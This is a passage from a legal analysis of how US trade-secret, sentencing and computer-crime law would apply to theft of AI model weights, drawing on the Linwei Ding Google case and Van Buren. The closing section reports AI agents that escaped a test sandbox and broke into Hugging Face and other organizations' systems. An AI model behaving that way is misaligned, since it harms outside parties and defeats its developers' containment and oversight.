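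Another amendment, on January 14, 2013, raised the fines for economic espionage. The maximum for an individual rose from $500,000 to $5 million, and the maximum for an organization became $10 million or three times the value of the secret, whichever is greater. The maximum prison term stayed at 15 years. In 2016 Congress made a similar change for organizations under § 1832, which had capped their fines at $5 million.

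The value of a secret includes the research and other costs that the organization avoided by stealing it. A company that stole weights instead of spending $100 million to produce its own could therefore face a fine of $300 million. Unlike a $5 million fine, that would at least exceed what the company saved. For an individual thief, prison is still the penalty that matters most.

### How a maximum becomes a sentence

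Federal judges begin sentencing with the Sentencing Guidelines, a manual that gives each crime an offense level. A table converts the level and the defendant's criminal record into a recommended range of months in prison. Both trade secret crimes fall under guideline § 2B1.1, which covers theft and fraud in general. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) starts them at level 6 and adds as many as 30 levels depending on the loss amount.

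The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) raised the loss thresholds for inflation on November 1, 2026, the first such adjustment since 2015. The table below shows selected steps for a defendant with no criminal record, before any other adjustment.

| Loss | Levels added | Offense level | Recommended range |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9,000 or less | 0 | 6 | 0–6 months |
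| More than $350,000 | 12 | 18 | 27–33 months |
| More than $5 million | 18 | 24 | 51–63 months |
| More than $35 million | 22 | 28 | 78–97 months |
| More than $90 million | 24 | 30 | 97–121 months |
| More than $200 million | 26 | 32 | 121–151 months |
| More than $750 million | 30 | 36 | 188–235 months |

The change helps some defendants. A loss of $78 million, the reported cost of training GPT-4, would have added 24 levels under the old thresholds and now adds 22. That lowers the bottom of the sentencing range from 97 months to 78.

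Suppose an engineer with a clean record copies weights that cost $100 million to develop, intending to take them to a rival. The FBI arrests the engineer before the rival sees the file, and a jury convicts on one count under § 1832. If the judge sets the loss at the development cost, the offense level is 30 (a base of 6 plus 24 for the loss), and the guidelines recommend 97 to 121 months, though the ten-year statutory maximum lowers the top of the range to 120. If the judge instead sets the loss at the fall in the weights' value, it is close to zero, because the developer kept its copy, the weights are still secret and no competitor has used them. The offense level then stays at 6, and the recommended range is zero to six months.

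So the same theft can lead to a recommended sentence of at least eight years if judges use development cost, or at most six months if they use lost value. With the 20% overall chance of conviction used earlier, the expected penalty would be at least 19 months in prison using development cost and at most five weeks using lost value.

The guideline allows for either figure. It lists the cost of developing a trade secret and the reduction in its value as alternative factors for estimating the loss, and the judge needs only a reasonable estimate. Prosecutors can say that development cost is a fair measure of what the thief took, and that a thief should not benefit because the FBI acted quickly. The defense can reply that these factors are only for estimating a loss, which the guideline defines as monetary harm, and that an owner who has lost no money has no loss to estimate. On the text alone,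 the defense seems to have the better argument about actual loss.

Under the federal sentencing guideline, loss means the greater of actual and intended loss, and intended loss includes harm that could never have happened, as in a sting operation. An engineer who planned to help a rival take the developer's customers may therefore have intended a large loss without causing any. But intended loss includes only harm that the defendant "purposely sought to inflict", while a jury can convict under § 1832 if the thief merely knew that the owner would be injured. Someone who wanted a better job, and regarded the harm to the old employer as a side effect, could be guilty and still have an intended loss of zero.

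Lawyers for Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, sought a sentencing range of zero to six months, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss and that prosecutors could not show Ding intended any, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). The sentencing guideline allows courts to use the thief's gain instead of loss only when there is a loss that the court cannot reasonably determine.

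A thief who publishes the weights is worse off, because publication can destroy most of the weights' commercial value, so the loss could be high by either measure. If prosecutors can prove the intent that § 1832 requires, the most harmful act carries the longest recommended sentence, as Stigler's principle of marginal deterrence requires.

### Other adjustments

The loss calculation mostly leaves out harm to third parties, because it counts only harm that is readily measurable in money. If a stolen model helped someone build a weapon, that alone would not raise the loss amount. However, the guideline adds two levels, with a minimum of level 14, if the offense involved a conscious or reckless risk of death or serious injury. A prosecutor could try to apply this increase to the theft of a model with dangerous abilities, but the defense could dispute the link between copying a file and a risk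 of death.

The offense level also rises by two if the defendant knew or intended that the secret would leave the United States. If the defendant knew or intended that the offense would benefit a foreign government, it rises by four instead, again with a minimum of 14. In the $100 million example, those four levels would raise the range to 151–188 months, which includes the 15-year maximum in § 1831. With a loss near zero, the minimum of 14 would bring the range to 15–21 months. A spy who was caught early could thus have a much lower recommended sentence than an ordinary thief whose judge measured the loss by development cost.

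Once the loss exceeds $200 million, the recommended range starts at 121 months, one month more than the maximum for a single § 1832 count. A thief convicted on one count therefore faces no more prison time for stealing weights worth $1 billion than for stealing weights worth $201 million. Prosecutors can seek a longer sentence by charging several counts if the thief took several secrets or copied them on several occasions, and a judge can order the terms to run one after another.

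### Sentences outside the range

The guidelines are advisory, so a judge must calculate the range but can impose a sentence above or below it, up to the statutory maximum. The manual used to authorize some of these sentences, called "departures", for particular reasons. The Commission eliminated departures in November 2025, as part of changes that gave judges more discretion, according to The Federal Docket's *2025 U.S. Sentencing Guidelines Go Into Effect* (2025). Judges now go outside the range by applying the general sentencing statute, 18 U.S.C. § 3553, which requires them to consider factors such as the seriousness of the offense, the defendant's history and the need to deter others. A judge could therefore impose several years if he or she thought a near-zero loss understated the seriousness of stealing frontier weights, or decide that eight years was too much for a first offender who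 never used the file.

Actual sentences vary widely. An engineer named Gong pleaded guilty to stealing trade secret technology with military uses, and the U.S. Department of Justice said the plea agreement put the intended loss above $3.5 million. Under the thresholds then in force, that loss corresponded to offense level 24 and a range of 51–63 months before other adjustments. Gong faced up to ten years in prison and received nearly four. A guilty plea usually lowers the offense level, which may partly explain why the sentence fell below that range.

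Walter Liew was sentenced in 2014 to 15 years in prison for stealing DuPont's process for making a white pigment, according to Sidley. Prosecutors said he had supplied the technology to Chinese state-owned companies under contracts worth about $28 million, and that the companies had used it to design production lines. If an engineer were arrested with an unused copy of a model's weights, the judge would have no contracts or production lines from which to estimate the loss.

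## What happened in the Google engineer's case?

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand internal documents about the company's AI supercomputers while he was trying to become a technology executive in China. The documents described chips, networking equipment and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Prosecutors charged him with both crimes in the Economic Espionage Act, economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. A San Francisco jury convicted him on every count in January 2026, but the judge later threw out the economic espionage convictions and sentenced him to slightly less than a year in prison for theft of trade secrets. The case shows how the Act deals with stolen AI know-how, but it offers only indirect evidence about stolen models because none of the charges concerned model weights.

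### How the documents left Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centers. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), the job gave him permission to see confidential material on the data centers' hardware and software and on the AI models they supported. He had signed an agreement to use such material only for Google's benefit and to keep no copies after leaving.

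Ding was also in touch with a recruiter in China from August 2020, according to The Wire China's article on the trial. The recruiter introduced him to six Chinese companies, without much success. One thought he had too little experience developing GPUs, the chips that most AI developers use. In May 2022 he had a video call with the chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a startup that wanted a chief technology officer. On May 21 he uploaded 129 files of Google material to a personal cloud account. Rongshu offered him the job in June, at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800). By the end of July he had uploaded nearly 600 documents.

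The engineer copied text and screenshots from Google's internal pages into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded the PDFs. A Google security manager testified that this removed the authors' names and folder locations that the company's monitoring software used to recognize sensitive documents.

Ding seems to have known that the documents were confidential. In August 2022, Rongshu's chairman asked him to tell the company's engineers about Google's internal library, and asked whether it was confidential. Ding answered that the documents were confidential, but that a person's knowledge no longer was after they left the job. His answer was close to the law, which lets engineers take their general skills to a new employer, but Ding was still working for Google and was taking documents.

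Ding spent the winter in China helping Rongshu raise money. Several large investment firms met him in April 2023, but none invested. One wanted more detail on how the technology would work. Prosecutors later told the jury that Ding uploaded more Google documents when investors asked for technical details, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). This series of uploads ended on May 2, 2023.

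By then he had left Rongshu to start his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which planned to build software for AI supercomputers. He applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese program that funds and trains startups, and named a Google vice president as a reference. Prosecutors said he had never met the executive and had set up the executive's email address himself. MiraclePlus accepted him, and on November 24, 2023, he pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. In a document from the same week, the company proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

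### How Google found out

Google at first detected only a small part of the copying. On December 2, 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded 66 files to a second personal account. Some contained information about Google employees, which made the security team suspect he was planning to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator called him on December 8, when it was 1 a.m. in Beijing. Ding said he had no other job and was not looking for one, and he signed an affidavit stating that he had deleted all confidential material. The investigator closed the case without learning of the earlier uploads.

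Ding then downloaded the earlier documents from his cloud account to his own laptop. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* dates this to less than two weeks before he resigned on December 26, so the download must have come after the affidavit. He had also booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7.

Google discovered the rest because an unknown source told the company about the Beijing pitch. Around December 29, Google suspended Ding's access, searched his activity logs and found uploads going back to May 2022. Security footage showed an intern scanning Ding's badge at the office on days when he was in China. Before Google locked his work laptop, Ding deleted thousands of PDFs from it. Google went to the FBI on January 5, and agents broke down his door the next morning.

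About 19 months had passed since the first upload. Google did log file transfers, restrict the most sensitive material to relevant staff and have an automatic alert for employees who appeared to be in two places at once. But its software for tracking uploads and downloads recorded six million events a day, and the company did not notice that Ding's badge was in California while his laptop was in China. His chance of detection, which is one factor in the expected penalty, was low until he advertised his plans on stage. If the tip had come ten days later, he would probably have been in Beijing, where American authorities could not have arrested him.

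### The charges and the trial

A grand jury charged Ding on March 5, 2024 with four counts of theft of trade secrets. According to the Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), the counts covered two versions of the TPU (Google's own AI chip), Google's GPU systems and the software that assigns work to both kinds of chip.

On February 4, 2025, a grand jury replaced those charges with 14 counts. Prosecutors sorted the material into seven categories: three on TPUs, two on GPUs, and two on a network card that moves data quickly between machines. Each category was the basis for one count of theft of trade secrets and one count of economic espionage. All 14 counts covered the same period, from June 2022 to April 17, 2023.

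Ding asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss the espionage counts, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria refused because § 1831 doesn't require that, Courthouse News reported. But at a hearing in April 2025, he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

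Accounts of the case give very different figures for what Ding took, because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 500 files | Confidential files in Ding's first cloud account, as prosecutors alleged in March 2024 |
| More than 1,000 files | Confidential files in that account, as prosecutors alleged in February 2025 |
| 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages | Everything that prosecutors said at trial he had uploaded in 2022 and 2023 |
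| 105 documents | The documents that prosecutors said contained trade secrets |
| 2,425 pages | The pages that prosecutors said contained trade secrets |
| 66 files | The separate upload in December 2023 that Google noticed first |

The most important figures for the verdict are the 105 documents and 2,425 pages, because copying a document is theft of trade secrets only if the document contains a trade secret. About five-sixths of the pages Ding uploaded were outside the charges.

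The trial lasted 11 days in January 2026. Much of the defense concerned whether the documents were trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them. Some carried no confidentiality notice, and Google had already published some of the information in patents. A defense expert, Steve Novak, found it "very implausible" that anyone could rebuild even part of Google's system from the 105 documents. Prosecution experts testified that the documents would let a rival skip much of the design work, on which Google had spent more than ten years and millions of dollars.

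Ding's lawyers also disputed the evidence of intent. They said he took notes to remember his work, and that he never used the documents, gave them to anyone or tried to sell them. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the alleged secrets to anyone or opened them after uploading them. They also could not use his FBI interview, which Chhabria excluded because the agents had not read him his rights.

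On January 29, after about three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts. Jurors had to mark which documents they considered trade secrets, so they must have found at least one in each category. They evidently found that Google had taken reasonable measures even though 160,000 people had access. This fits the low bar that courts have set, at least where everyone with access owes the company a duty of secrecy.

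### Why the espionage convictions did not stand

Ding's lawyers asked Chhabria to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. In June he rejected their claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury. Later that month he upheld the theft convictions. On August 20, 2026, he acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts.

A judge can acquit a defendant after a jury conviction only if no rational jury could have found guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, so such acquittals are unusual. Miller (2026), in *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, reported that Chhabria called this "the rare criminal trial" in which the government had won a conviction without enough evidence of one element. That element was intent to benefit the Chinese government, or knowledge that the theft would benefit it.

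The biggest weakness in the prosecution's case was timing. Ding was charged over uploads that ended in April 2023, so prosecutors had to prove what he intended or knew by then, but their best evidence of links to the Chinese state came from the following autumn. In November 2023 he told MiraclePlus that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, would invest 10 million yuan in Zhisuan under certain conditions. He also met officials from a government-sponsored technology park in Chongqing and circulated a presentation that cited Chinese government policies on AI. In December he applied to a government talent program, writing that his product would "help China to have computing power infrastructure capabilities" at the international level.

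Many of the alleged secrets had left Google long before these events. Ding uploaded 55 of them between May and July 2022, when his known contacts in China were a recruiter and people at private companies.

Prosecutors answered that the jury could infer the earlier intent from the later conduct. At a hearing in June, one of them argued that Ding could have conceived the plan to work with Chinese state bodies as early as May 2022, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Such arguments are normal, since jurors rarely have direct evidence of what a defendant was thinking. But by the time of that later conduct, Ding had left Rongshu, failed to raise money from private investors and founded his own company. He may have turned to state customers only because private money was hard to get.

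Prosecutors also relied on the download to Ding's laptop in December 2023, when the evidence of state links already existed. They called the uploads and the download "two separate instances of the same crime", according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. Chhabria replied that Ding had already stolen the documents and doubted that moving them to another device could be a new theft. He also thought that prosecutors had never asked the jury to treat the download as a separate theft.

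The statute partly supports prosecutors on the download, because it prohibits downloading and copying a secret without authorization and possessing one known to be stolen. But the period covered by the charges ended eight months before the download. Grant Fondo, one of Ding's lawyers, told the court that prosecutors "could have cured it with a few sentences" at trial. In a future case, prosecutors might avoid the problem by charging the later copying separately, though they would need a judge who reads the statute more broadly than Chhabria did.

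### Benefiting a government or making money from it

Chhabria thought even the evidence from autumn 2023 was weak. He found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in it. He wrote that by then Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

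This reasoning is easier to challenge than the point about dates. A thief can make money from a government and benefit it at the same time. A state-owned company that buys a working AI supercomputer gets something it wanted, and Chhabria had already ruled that the state need not have sponsored the theft. The Justice Department argued that Ding intended to benefit two state-controlled entities by helping to develop a supercomputer and custom chips.

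In Chhabria's favor, hoping to win state customers falls some way short of intending the theft itself to benefit them, and Ding had no product to sell. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Two practicing lawyers, Adams and Brown (2026), conclude in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of an intended foreign benefit. That seems right, if slightly odd, since it is difficult to prove that someone with no workable plan intended to help a state.

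Before trial, prosecutors had also argued that Ding knew his startup's success would help China catch up in computing power. That would benefit a country, but § 1831 requires a benefit to a government, or to a person or organization acting for it or under its control. One prosecutor told the jury that it is "not a crime to want to help China succeed".

None of this helped Ding on the theft counts, because under § 1832 the intended beneficiary can be a private startup. Chhabria found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the documents, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). Zhisuan did not exist as a company for most of the period when he was uploading them, but Ding and his business partner were already forming it. Prosecutors also did not need to prove that he used or sold the documents.

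### The sentence and the appeals

On September 1, 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). He also ordered Ding to pay about $189,000 in restitution. Reports differ on the fine. Miller gives $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives $25,000. Either amount is far below the maximum of $250,000 per count.

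The missing day may matter to Ding, who is a Chinese citizen with a green card. Under US immigration law, a prison term of a year or more can turn a theft offense into an "aggravated felony", which usually leads to deportation.

Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, arguing that Google had lost nothing. MLex reported that they disputed the government's theory that Ding had intended a large loss by citing Judge Chhabria's finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his startup off the ground.

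Ding's lawyers proposed a range with a maximum of six months. His sentence was roughly twice that, but far below what the guidelines recommend for a loss in the millions. Judges can go outside the range, so the sentence doesn't show which loss figure Chhabria accepted. By ordering restitution, he rejected the defense's view that Google was owed nothing, but $189,000 is unlikely to be his estimate of what the secrets were worth. Restitution repays a victim's actual losses, which can include some of the cost of helping with an investigation, and Google still had its technology.

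Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, published in October 2026 after the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network. Prosecutors can also appeal an acquittal that a judge enters after a guilty verdict, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* notes, though in August the Justice Department had not said whether it would appeal Chhabria's acquittal of Ding on the espionage charges. If an appeals court disagreed with Chhabria, it could restore the jury's verdict on those charges without a second trial.

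### How a theft of weights would differ

Some of Ding's defenses would be much weaker for an engineer who copied model weights. His lawyers could argue that nobody could rebuild Google's system from 105 documents, but a buyer of stolen weights would not need to rebuild anything. Ding could also describe his files as notes on his own work, which would be an implausible description of terabytes of numbers. A developer can also limit access to its weights to far fewer than 160,000 people, which would make it easier to show that it took reasonable measures to keep them secret.

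Ding avoided detection by using a notes app, which also would not work for weights, because the file would be several terabytes. But late detection would do more harm if weights were stolen. Google's 19-month delay in detecting Ding's theft seems to have done it little harm, because he did so little with the documents. Someone who received stolen weights might have had most of the model's benefit by then.

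The same timing problem could arise again. Suppose an engineer copies weights in March, planning to sell them to a private company, and finds a state-backed buyer in October. On Chhabria's reasoning, the copying in March would be theft of trade secrets but not economic espionage. Sending the file to the buyer in October should count as economic espionage, because § 1831 also covers sending a secret and the engineer would by then know who would benefit. Prosecutors could not show that Ding ever sent files to such a buyer. The gap would mostly help thieves whom the FBI arrests before they deliver anything, and they could still be charged with theft of trade secrets under § 1832. Because Chhabria is a trial judge, his ruling also does not bind other judges.

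Ding's short sentence is a poor guide to what someone would receive for stealing model weights. An engineer caught with model weights would find it harder to claim they couldn't exploit them, because running a finished model takes far less skill than building a supercomputer from design documents. And if the judge accepted development cost as the measure of loss, prosecutors could calculate the cost of training a model more easily than the cost of Google's ten years of chip and software design.

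## What do computer crime laws add?

Trade secret law punishes taking a secret, and computer crime law adds a penalty for breaking into the computer that holds it. The main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, 18 U.S.C. § 1030, makes outside hackers easier to prosecute because the government does not have to prove that the weights were a trade secret or that the thief meant for anyone to profit. But since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, the CFAA has done little against insiders who copy files that their accounts could already open.

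### What the Act punishes

Section 1030(a)(2) of the Act best fits weight theft. It covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or exceeds authorized access, and so obtains information. The computer must be a "protected computer". A frontier developer's servers would easily qualify, because the statute's text in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* defines the term to include any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, even one abroad.

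A first offense under (a)(2) normally carries at most one year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private gain, acted to further another crime or civil wrong, or obtained information worth more than $5,000. Frontier weights are worth far more than $5,000, so almost any break-in to copy them would be a felony. A hacker who leaks weights on principle might not be liable under § 1832 of the Economic Espionage Act but would still face up to five years under (a)(2).

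Subsection (a)(4) of the Act also punishes computer fraud. A thief who tricks an employee into revealing a password, logs in as that employee and copies the weights probably commits this offense too. The charge adds little, because the maximum sentence is again five years and the prosecutor must also prove intent to defraud.

Damage is harder to establish when someone steals weights. The Act defines damage as impairing the "integrity or availability" of data, a program, a system or information. Copying leaves the weights unchanged and available to their owner, so it does no damage in this sense, even if it ruins their commercial value. A thief who erases logs or disables monitoring software does cause damage, and the penalty depends on how deliberate the damage was.

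| Offense | What it punishes | Longest prison term, first offense | After an earlier conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Obtaining information by unauthorized access | 1 year, or 5 years with one of the factors above | 10 years |
| (a)(4) | Unauthorized access to further a fraud | 5 years | 10 years |
| (a)(5)(A) | Intentionally causing damage with code or commands | 1 year, or 10 years with a listed harm | 20 years |
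| (a)(5)(B) | Breaking in and recklessly causing damage | 1 year, or 5 years with a listed harm | 20 years |
| (a)(5)(C) | Breaking in and causing damage and loss | 1 year | 10 years |

The listed harms include a threat to public health or safety, damage to ten or more computers within a year, and losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Loss includes the victim's costs of investigating and repairing the damage, so a developer's losses would pass $5,000 very quickly. If someone intentionally causes damage under (a)(5)(A) and knowingly or recklessly causes a death by doing so, the maximum sentence is life in prison.

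Two rarer offenses could also apply. Extortion, which carries up to five years in prison, covers a thief who demands money not to publish stolen data. If the government formally determined that a model's weights needed protection for national defense, a hacker who passed them to someone not entitled to have them could face ten years in prison under (a)(1).

For an ordinary theft, though, the CFAA is the milder law. In the earlier $100 million example, the sentencing guidelines recommended at least 97 months if the judge used development cost as the loss, but the maximum sentence for a single (a)(2) count is 60 months.

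### The sergeant and the license plate

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court decided what it means to exceed authorized access to a computer. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had asked Andrew Albo for a loan. Albo reported the request to the local sheriff's office, and the FBI then used him to test how far Van Buren would go for money. Albo offered Van Buren about $5,000 to look up a license plate in the state's law enforcement database, supposedly to check whether a woman was an undercover officer.

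Van Buren ran the search from his patrol car with his own valid login. He knew this broke his department's policy because he had been trained not to use the database for personal purposes. A jury convicted him of a felony under (a)(2), the trial judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld the conviction. The Supreme Court reversed it by six votes to three.

Both sides agreed that Van Buren had permission to use the database and to look up license plates in it, so the case depended on how the Act defines exceeding authorized access. The definition covers using permitted access to get information that the user "is not entitled so to obtain". The government read "so" to mean "in those circumstances", which would make the definition cover breaches of any limit that an employer had clearly stated. Van Buren read it to mean "by using a computer that he is allowed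 to use".

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, agreed with Van Buren. She gave the example of an employee who may open Folder Y but not Folder X. Taking information from Folder X violates the Act, but taking it from Folder Y does not, whatever the employee wants it for. She called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry," in which a person either can or cannot enter a computer system, and likewise a given area within it.

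The majority had several reasons besides grammar. Outside hackers break the law by entering a computer that is closed to them, so it made sense to treat inside hackers the same way. The 1984 version of the law expressly mentioned the purposes for which people used their access, but Congress later removed those words. The government's reading would also make it a crime for an employee to read the news on a work computer against company policy.

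Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito, according to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*. Thomas argued that people are "entitled" to information only when they have proper grounds for obtaining it. His reading is closer to how most people would describe what Van Buren did. The majority conceded that the government might have had a point if the Act had left "exceeds authorized access" undefined, but the Act defines the phrase.

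### What this means for weights

An engineer who copies weights for a rival does not violate (a)(2) of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if the engineer's account could already open the file. In *Van Buren*, the government gave the similar example of an employee who pulls information from a permitted folder to help draft a résumé for a competitor. Under the Court's reading, that employee does not violate the Act, and nothing in the opinion suggests that a more valuable file would change the result. Prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, who also had permission to see confidential material, only under the Economic Espionage Act.

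| Person | Conduct | Does it violate (a)(2)? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside hacker | Logs in with a stolen password and copies the weights | Yes, because the whole system was closed to the hacker |
| Employee with access | Copies weights that the employee's account can open and takes them to a rival | No, though it can still be theft of trade secrets |
| Evaluator who enters a closed area | Has a test account, but uses a software flaw to open the folder holding the weights | Yes, because that folder was closed to the evaluator |
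| Evaluator who breaks the terms | Has permission to open the weights, but uses them for a purpose the contract forbids | No, though the evaluator may be liable under the contract and trade secret law |

So the developer's own settings largely determine which insiders the CFAA covers. If 500 engineers can open the weights, none of them violates (a)(2) by copying the file. If the developer cuts the list to 10, the other 490 would have to enter an area that is off limits to them. A developer could also let evaluators run a model without letting them read the weights file, and an evaluator who got around that restriction would probably be entering an off-limits area too.

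Taking the weights may not be a CFAA offense for an insider with full access to them, but covering up the theft can be. The offense of intentional damage in (a)(5)(A) requires unauthorized damage, but not unauthorized access. An engineer who was allowed to open the weights but not to delete the developer's access logs could therefore commit this offense by deleting the logs. The maximum sentence is ten years if the loss is at least $5,000.

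In a footnote to *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers can put part of a computer off limits under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), or whether contracts and policies can too. Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, reads the decision as making the Act a law against trespass, under which breaking a promise online is not a crime. Kerr, a law professor who had urged the Court to count only technical barriers, thinks the best test is authentication, such as a password check, and notes that another footnote supports this. If a contract forbids an evaluator ever to open a certain folder, but the developer forgets to lock it, a court could still decide either way whether opening it violates the Act.

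### The Justice Department's charging policy

In May 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice limited the cases that its prosecutors may bring. Under *9-48.000*, a section of its manual for prosecutors, they may charge someone with exceeding authorized access only if code or configuration divides the computer into areas and the defendant knowingly entered a forbidden one. The section makes a narrow exception where a contract or policy bans access to particular files in all circumstances. That exception might cover the evaluator who opens the unlocked folder, although it fits awkwardly with the rule that code or configuration must set the boundary.

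The policy also makes federal hacking charges unlikely for most distillation. Prosecutors may not charge someone merely for violating the terms of a service open to the general public, and the policy lists creating fictional accounts on some websites as an example of such a violation. This would be an obstacle to charges over the roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic described. But the department treats access as unauthorized once the owner has expressly revoked permission, for instance in a clear letter that the user has received and understood. A developer that knows who is distilling its model, or that has ended an evaluation, can therefore strengthen a later case by sending such a letter.

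The best-known part of the policy protects good-faith security research. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, this policy was the first to direct prosecutors not to charge people for such research. To qualify, a person must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, try to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to improve security. Finding a flaw in order to extort the owner does not qualify.

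An evaluator would have a good claim to this protection if they found a way into the weights store, stopped there and reported the flaw, but not if they took home a copy of the weights, because demonstrating the flaw doesn't require one. It is less clear whether the policy covers research into a model's behavior, such as testing whether the model will help someone build a weapon, because the definition mentions only security flaws and vulnerabilities.

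The protection is also weaker than a legal defense. By its own terms, the policy creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. It does not bind state prosecutors or companies that sue. An evaluator who wants certainty needs the developer's written permission. The manual still dates the last update to May 2022, so there seems to be no later version.

According to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The 2022 policy already directed prosecutors to weigh the deterrent value of a case, including whether the defendant abused "a position of trust or otherwise sensitive level of access". That description fits an evaluator fairly well, but this factor matters only if the evaluator has violated the Act.

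### Wire fraud and stolen goods

Prosecutors can sometimes use older laws, such as the wire fraud statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1343, where the CFAA falls short. Wire fraud covers schemes to obtain money or property by deception using electronic communications across state or national borders. It carries up to 20 years in prison, more than either trade secret crime. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a newspaper's confidential business information was property even though it was intangible, so secret weights should count as property too.

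The prosecutor must still prove deception. A hacker who poses as an employee plainly deceives the developer. If an employee copies a file, the prosecutor can argue that the employee only pretended to honor a duty of confidentiality, which is roughly what happened in *Carpenter*. The Supreme Court has also limited what counts as taking property. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), it held that depriving someone of information they need for a business decision is not enough by itself.

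The National Stolen Property Act carries up to ten years in prison, but it is much less useful for weights because the court in the Aleynikov case held that it does not cover uploaded code. The law would probably cover a thief who took the developer's own hard drive containing the weights, but not one who sent the same file over the internet.

### When an AI agent breaks in

All these laws assume that a person decided to commit the crime. Nobody had told OpenAI's models to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, but they did so in July 2026, apparently to look for the answers to a test. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computers, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models escaped their isolated test environment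 and reached Hugging Face over the internet.

The intrusion involved more than 17,000 recorded actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on July 16, 2026, reported unauthorized access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with the public models the company hosts. Hugging Face did not yet know whose system was responsible, but OpenAI announced on July 21 that its own models were. Nobody has reported that the agents stole a model's weights, but a similar agent could steal weights if they helped it complete a task.

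*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the published accounts would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit who helped develop its policy on good-faith research, said he would not look to a charge under the current Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

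The difficulty is intent, because each of the CFAA offenses in the table above requires intentional or knowing conduct. The CFAA's definition of a "person" includes companies but not software, and a company's criminal intent normally comes from the people who act for it. According to the published accounts, nobody at OpenAI wanted the models to enter Hugging Face.

Some lawyers think prosecutors could get around this. Cohen and her co-authors point to (a)(5)(B), which covers reckless damage, and argue that testing a hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside may be reckless. Their argument seems to stretch the statute, because even when the damage is only reckless, the offender must have accessed the computer intentionally.

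The precedents they cite have the same weakness. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld Morris's conviction after his self-copying program spread across university, government and military computers and caused damage without further direction from him. But he had built it to spread to other people's computers, so the access was deliberate even if the damage was not. Their other example, *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), was a civil suit over a software update that the carmaker had chosen to send, whereas OpenAI had tried, however badly, to contain its models.

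A better argument is that later incidents will be harder to excuse. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks only the first company could say it didn't know its agents might do this. Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organizations' systems during tests. Still, knowing that something might happen is normally recklessness rather than intent. A prosecutor would have a much stronger case if managers were practically certain that their agents would break into other companies and ran the agents anyway.

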